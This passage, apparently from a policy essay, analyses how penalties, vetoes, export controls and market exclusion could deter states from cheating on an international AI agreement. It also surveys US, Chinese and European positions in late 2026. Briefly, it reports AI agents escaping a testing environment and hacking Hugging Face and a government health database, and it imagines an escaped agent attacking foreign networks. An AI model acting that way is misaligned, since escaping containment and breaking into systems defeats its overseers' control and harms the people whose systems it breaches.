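| Permanent member with more to gain and less to lose, certain penalty | 0.7 | 1 | 6 | 4.2 | 5 | No |

The figures are illustrative. Treating the Council's decision and other states' decisions as independent makes little difference, because even if the Council acted only when other states did, q would be 40%, still above one third. The size of the other states' penalties matters much more. If those penalties are 5 units instead of 10, the expected loss falls to 0.9 × (0.05 × 10 + 0.40 × 5), or 2.25, and cheating is worthwhile again.

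The inequality also assumes that the cheater keeps its gain after inspectors catch it, and that its leaders care only about the average outcome. Leaders might need less deterring if they feared losing office over an embargo, and would need more if they thought their country's survival depended on winning an AI race.

Another assumption is that inspectors never accuse innocent states. If they sometimes do, a state risks a penalty even when it complies, so only the extra risk from cheating deters it. p should then be the share of breaches that the monitor reports minus its false alarm rate. The neutral monitor in the earlier example reports 80% of breaches and accuses 5% of innocent states, so p is 0.75. With q at 0.43, cheating adds an expected loss of 0.75 × 0.43 × 10, or about 3.2 units, just above the gain of 3.

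The monitor that is eager to accuse catches more cheats, but cheating adds only about 1.9 units because the monitor also accuses so many innocent states. The figure is about 1.7 for the monitor that is afraid of triggering a penalty. So a monitor's neutrality helps deter states as well as persuade them. The real gap between neutral and biased monitors is probably wider, since other governments would be less willing to punish a state on the word of a monitor they considered biased.

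### The main subjects of monitoring

The Non-Proliferation Treaty largely avoided the problem of a monitored state with a veto, because it does not require safeguards in the Security Council's five permanent members. They have opened some civilian sites to the IAEA under voluntary agreements, but the agency mainly checks other countries, so when the five voted on penalties, they were judging other countries' conduct rather than their own. The five often disagreed about a particular country, as they did over Syria, but they shared an interest in keeping the number of nuclear powers small.

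An AI agency could not work this way, since the United States and China would be the main countries it had to monitor. The veto lowers q for both, and the other three quantities are probably less favourable too. A site with 100,000 chips would stand out less in a country with dozens of large data centres than in Northland, so p may be lower. L may be lower because a large economy can replace some of what an embargo cuts off. G may well be higher because a country already near the front in AI has more use for a secret lead.

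The last row of the table illustrates this combination, with a 70% chance of detection, a penalty worth 6 and a gain worth 5. Cheating is then worthwhile even if detection always leads to the penalty, so removing the veto would not be enough. The agreement would also need better monitoring, a harsher penalty or a way to make cheating less valuable, such as sharing the benefits of advanced AI with countries that comply.

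The Security Council could still be useful against a smaller country. If the United States and China both wanted to stop a forbidden training run there, neither would veto sanctions. But if the country were a close ally of one of them, it could expect the same protection that Russia gave Syria. An agreement that the Council enforced only against smaller countries would repeat the unequal bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

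Permanent members might also behave differently when the culprit is a company. If an American company hid a training run from the US government, the government would have its own reasons to punish the company and could do so under American law. The veto is a serious obstacle mainly when the government ordered the run, or learned of it and decided to protect it.

### Responding in time

Brundage warns that some dangerous changes in AI might take only hours or seconds, though he allows that the most dangerous activities could take months or more.

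Delay weakens deterrence because a late penalty may do the cheater less harm. By the time an embargo begins, the cheater may have used its new AI system to replace foreign suppliers or to gain a military advantage that frightens other countries into dropping the embargo. Suppose each year of delay halves the loss. The permanent member with a 43% chance of being punished would be deterred only by a penalty of at least about 7.8 units, and a penalty that starts at 10 falls below that after four and a half months. After a delay of nearly 11 months, as in Iran's case, the penalty would be down to about 5.3 units, too small to deter it.

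Early detection can make up for some of this. Northland's run lasted 150 days, and inspectors who discovered it on day 60 would have found an unfinished model. Other countries could have threatened to act unless Northland stopped, at a point when it had gained little from the run. Once the run ended, the company could copy the model to other sites within hours, and no embargo could undo that. An agency that publishes quarterly reports might therefore deter much less than one that can announce a suspicion within days, even if both eventually detect the same breaches.

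Recent incidents suggest that governments respond slowly. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety of frontier AI about two months later, on 23 September, to hear briefings rather than decide on a response. That same day Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

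No government is known to have chosen either of these break-ins. A threat to punish states could have prevented them only indirectly, by giving governments a reason to supervise their companies more closely. For accidents like these, a quick warning to other countries is probably more useful than a penalty months later.

### Penalties outside the Council

Russia lost air routes and was suspended from FATF, which shows that other countries can punish a permanent member without the Security Council's approval. But Russia kept fighting in Ukraine for years, so the penalties were too small to outweigh what its government thought it was fighting for. In the inequality, this means L was too low even though q was high.

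Export controls are the most obvious penalty in an AI agreement. The United States can stop sales of advanced chips to most of the world without asking anyone. Cutting off sales would be a strong threat against Northland, which has no other source of comparable chips.

The threat is weaker against China, because American controls already deny it the best chips whether or not it complies. The United States tightened the controls again shortly before President Trump met President Xi in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The tightening may have slowed Chinese AI development, as was presumably intended. But each new restriction that applies regardless of China's conduct under an agreement leaves the United States with less to threaten later.

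China has similar leverage through rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In 2025 it put export controls on them in response to American tariffs. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that a year later the White House was still trying to bring shipments back to what it called appropriate levels. So China could harm the United States without a vote in the Security Council. But the harm would extend to the whole American economy and to other buyers, which makes export controls a crude response to a single hidden training run.

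Governments can also control the models themselves. In June 2026 an American export-control decision took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide. The United States did not need an inspector to report a breach or another government to agree, so it could act far more quickly than a referral would allow.

But the decision served what the American government saw as American interests. Users in other countries could not vote on it or appeal to an international body. Washington could use the same power against Northland by cutting its companies off from the models they rely on. Nobody could use it to restrain Washington, since a government that ordered a forbidden run at an American company would hardly issue an export control to stop it. National power can make q high for countries that depend on the United States while leaving it low for the United States.

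**Exclusion from markets** spreads the power more widely, because any large group of buyers can take part. The idea has support among scientists from both China and the West who meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* suggests that states could enforce an agreement on each other by making market access depend on compliance with global standards. Developers would first have to show their own national authorities that their systems would not cross agreed red lines. The proposal to certify countries' AI regulation relies on much the same penalty.

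The European Union could, for example, close its market to American models if the agency found the United States in breach. American companies would quickly lose customers and might press their government to comply. But the threat is weaker than it sounds. European businesses would lose tools they use every day, which would put pressure on their own governments to give in. And although the American government would decide whether a military or economic lead was worth the loss, the companies would bear most of it.

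Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including between a few countries and the rest of the world, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). This asymmetry also affects penalties, because the countries that would most want to punish a leading AI power are often those that depend on it.

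The Netherlands is a partial exception because ASML, which supplies TSMC's chipmaking machines, is based there. If the Dutch refused to supply new machines, every chip buyer would suffer, including American ones. But TSMC would keep the machines it already has, so the harm would come slowly, and it would also affect countries that had done nothing wrong.

Suspension by a rival is the most likely penalty for a cheating superpower. If inspectors report that the United States has exceeded the limit, China has its own reason to stop observing the limit, and no one can veto that decision. For this penalty, q might be close to 1, though L would be small if China could no longer catch up.

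An automatic suspension would also be easy to trigger by mistake. If inspectors review each of the two countries once a year, and each review of a compliant country has a 5% chance of ending in a false accusation, there is a 64% chance of at least one false accusation in ten years, so an agreement that collapsed at the first accusation would probably not last that long.

The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing on a limited response in advance. They might allow the injured country one training run of the same size as the hidden one, after which both would return to the limit unless inspectors found another breach. This would take away much of the cheater's gain without ending the agreement, and a false alarm would lead to one extra run. But the response would still be another dangerous run, which is a poor remedy if the agreement exists because such runs endanger everyone.

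### Where governments stood in late 2026

No government has agreed to penalties like these for AI, but some have begun to discuss a monitor. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published on 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the head of the European Commission asked companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model. They also wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents. For the longer term, they asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

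The number of supporting countries had risen to 21 by the next day. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Russia was not on the Finnish list either. The supporters included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, which together have a sizeable market but hold no vetoes.

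The leaders' cautious wording leaves open whether enabling verification means inspecting data centres or only developing tests for national regulators to use. The text mentions no penalties, so the institution would be close to a monitor-only body if governments ever created it. The proposal to convene states when a threshold is crossed would let governments discuss a dangerous new capability without accusing the country that developed it, which should make the meeting easier to call. They would still need to know quickly that someone had crossed the threshold.

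France used its presidency of the Security Council to call the meeting of 23 September. It argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, and so falls within the Council's responsibilities. This matters legally because the Council can impose sanctions only if it finds a threat to international peace. But a general finding that AI can threaten peace would not stop a permanent member from vetoing action in a particular case.

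Sam Altman of OpenAI asked governments for common standards and fast reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building systems that let states verify each other's commitments. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident. These proposals would mostly improve p, the probability of detecting a violation. In Xinhua's account, none of the speakers described what should happen to a state that broke its commitments.

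The United States opposed global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes him as saying that worries about control were no reason to pause development. He instead offered allies a share in the technology's benefits.

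China took the opposite position at the meeting and called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) explains that China does not object to international oversight within a UN framework. This is more encouraging than the American position, but China has given up little by taking it. A UN framework that left penalties to the Security Council would give China a veto over them, and the United States, with far more computing power, would have more sites to open to inspectors. China's willingness to accept inspectors in its own data centres would be a better test of its support for oversight.

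Britain and France are between these positions. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. France did not sign the September call but organized its own declaration, the Paris Call, on 9 November. Its first signatories were six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI but not Google or Meta.

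In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public collection of test results and methods. National authorities would oversee the companies, with help from independent evaluators. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also lists verification among the results that the signatories want urgently, a word missing from the Canadian version. The companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, but *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The complaint is fair about enforcement, but publishing results in a standard format would still help a future monitor compare companies without negotiating each disclosure.

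| Government | Position on international AI governance | What it had joined by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Rejects global governance | Dialogue and incident channel with China |
| China | Supports shared governance within the UN | Dialogue and incident channel with the United States |
| United Kingdom | Wants global standards, to be pursued through the G20 | Had not signed the September call when 21 countries had |
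| France | Wants the Security Council to consider frontier AI | Paris Call |
| The 21 countries and the European Commission | Want UN members to explore a new institution | September call; five of them also signed the Paris Call |

### What the United States and China agreed

The United States was negotiating directly with China while rejecting global rules. Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

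On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

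A direct channel between the American and Chinese governments could speed up warnings about AI incidents. If an American AI agent escaped and began attacking Chinese networks, a warning within the hour might let Chinese engineers protect them, and it might persuade their government that the attack was an accident. Both countries would benefit, so neither would need the threat of a penalty to use the channel. But the channel relies on the country where the incident happened to report it. A government that had broken an agreement on purpose would not report itself, so the channel cannot replace inspectors.

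Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

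A promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use force is valuable but very hard to monitor. Inspectors can count chips, but they could not sit in a command centre to see whether an officer really considered a target or simply approved what the software proposed. If the chance of detection were only 10%, deterring a gain of 3 units would take a penalty of at least 30, even if every detected violation were punished. The promise may hold anyway, because neither government wants a machine to start a war by mistake, but an AI agency could do little to verify it.

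*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the main unresolved issues between the United States and China, and analysts told CNA that the latest American curbs would test the two countries' truce (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). Yet the controls could also be the basis of a bargain. If the United States sold China more advanced chips on condition that inspectors could check how China used them, China would have something to lose by cheating. China could offer reliable supplies of rare earths on similar terms. Each country could then impose a penalty that the other could not veto, though both would have to accept that an inspector's report might trigger it.
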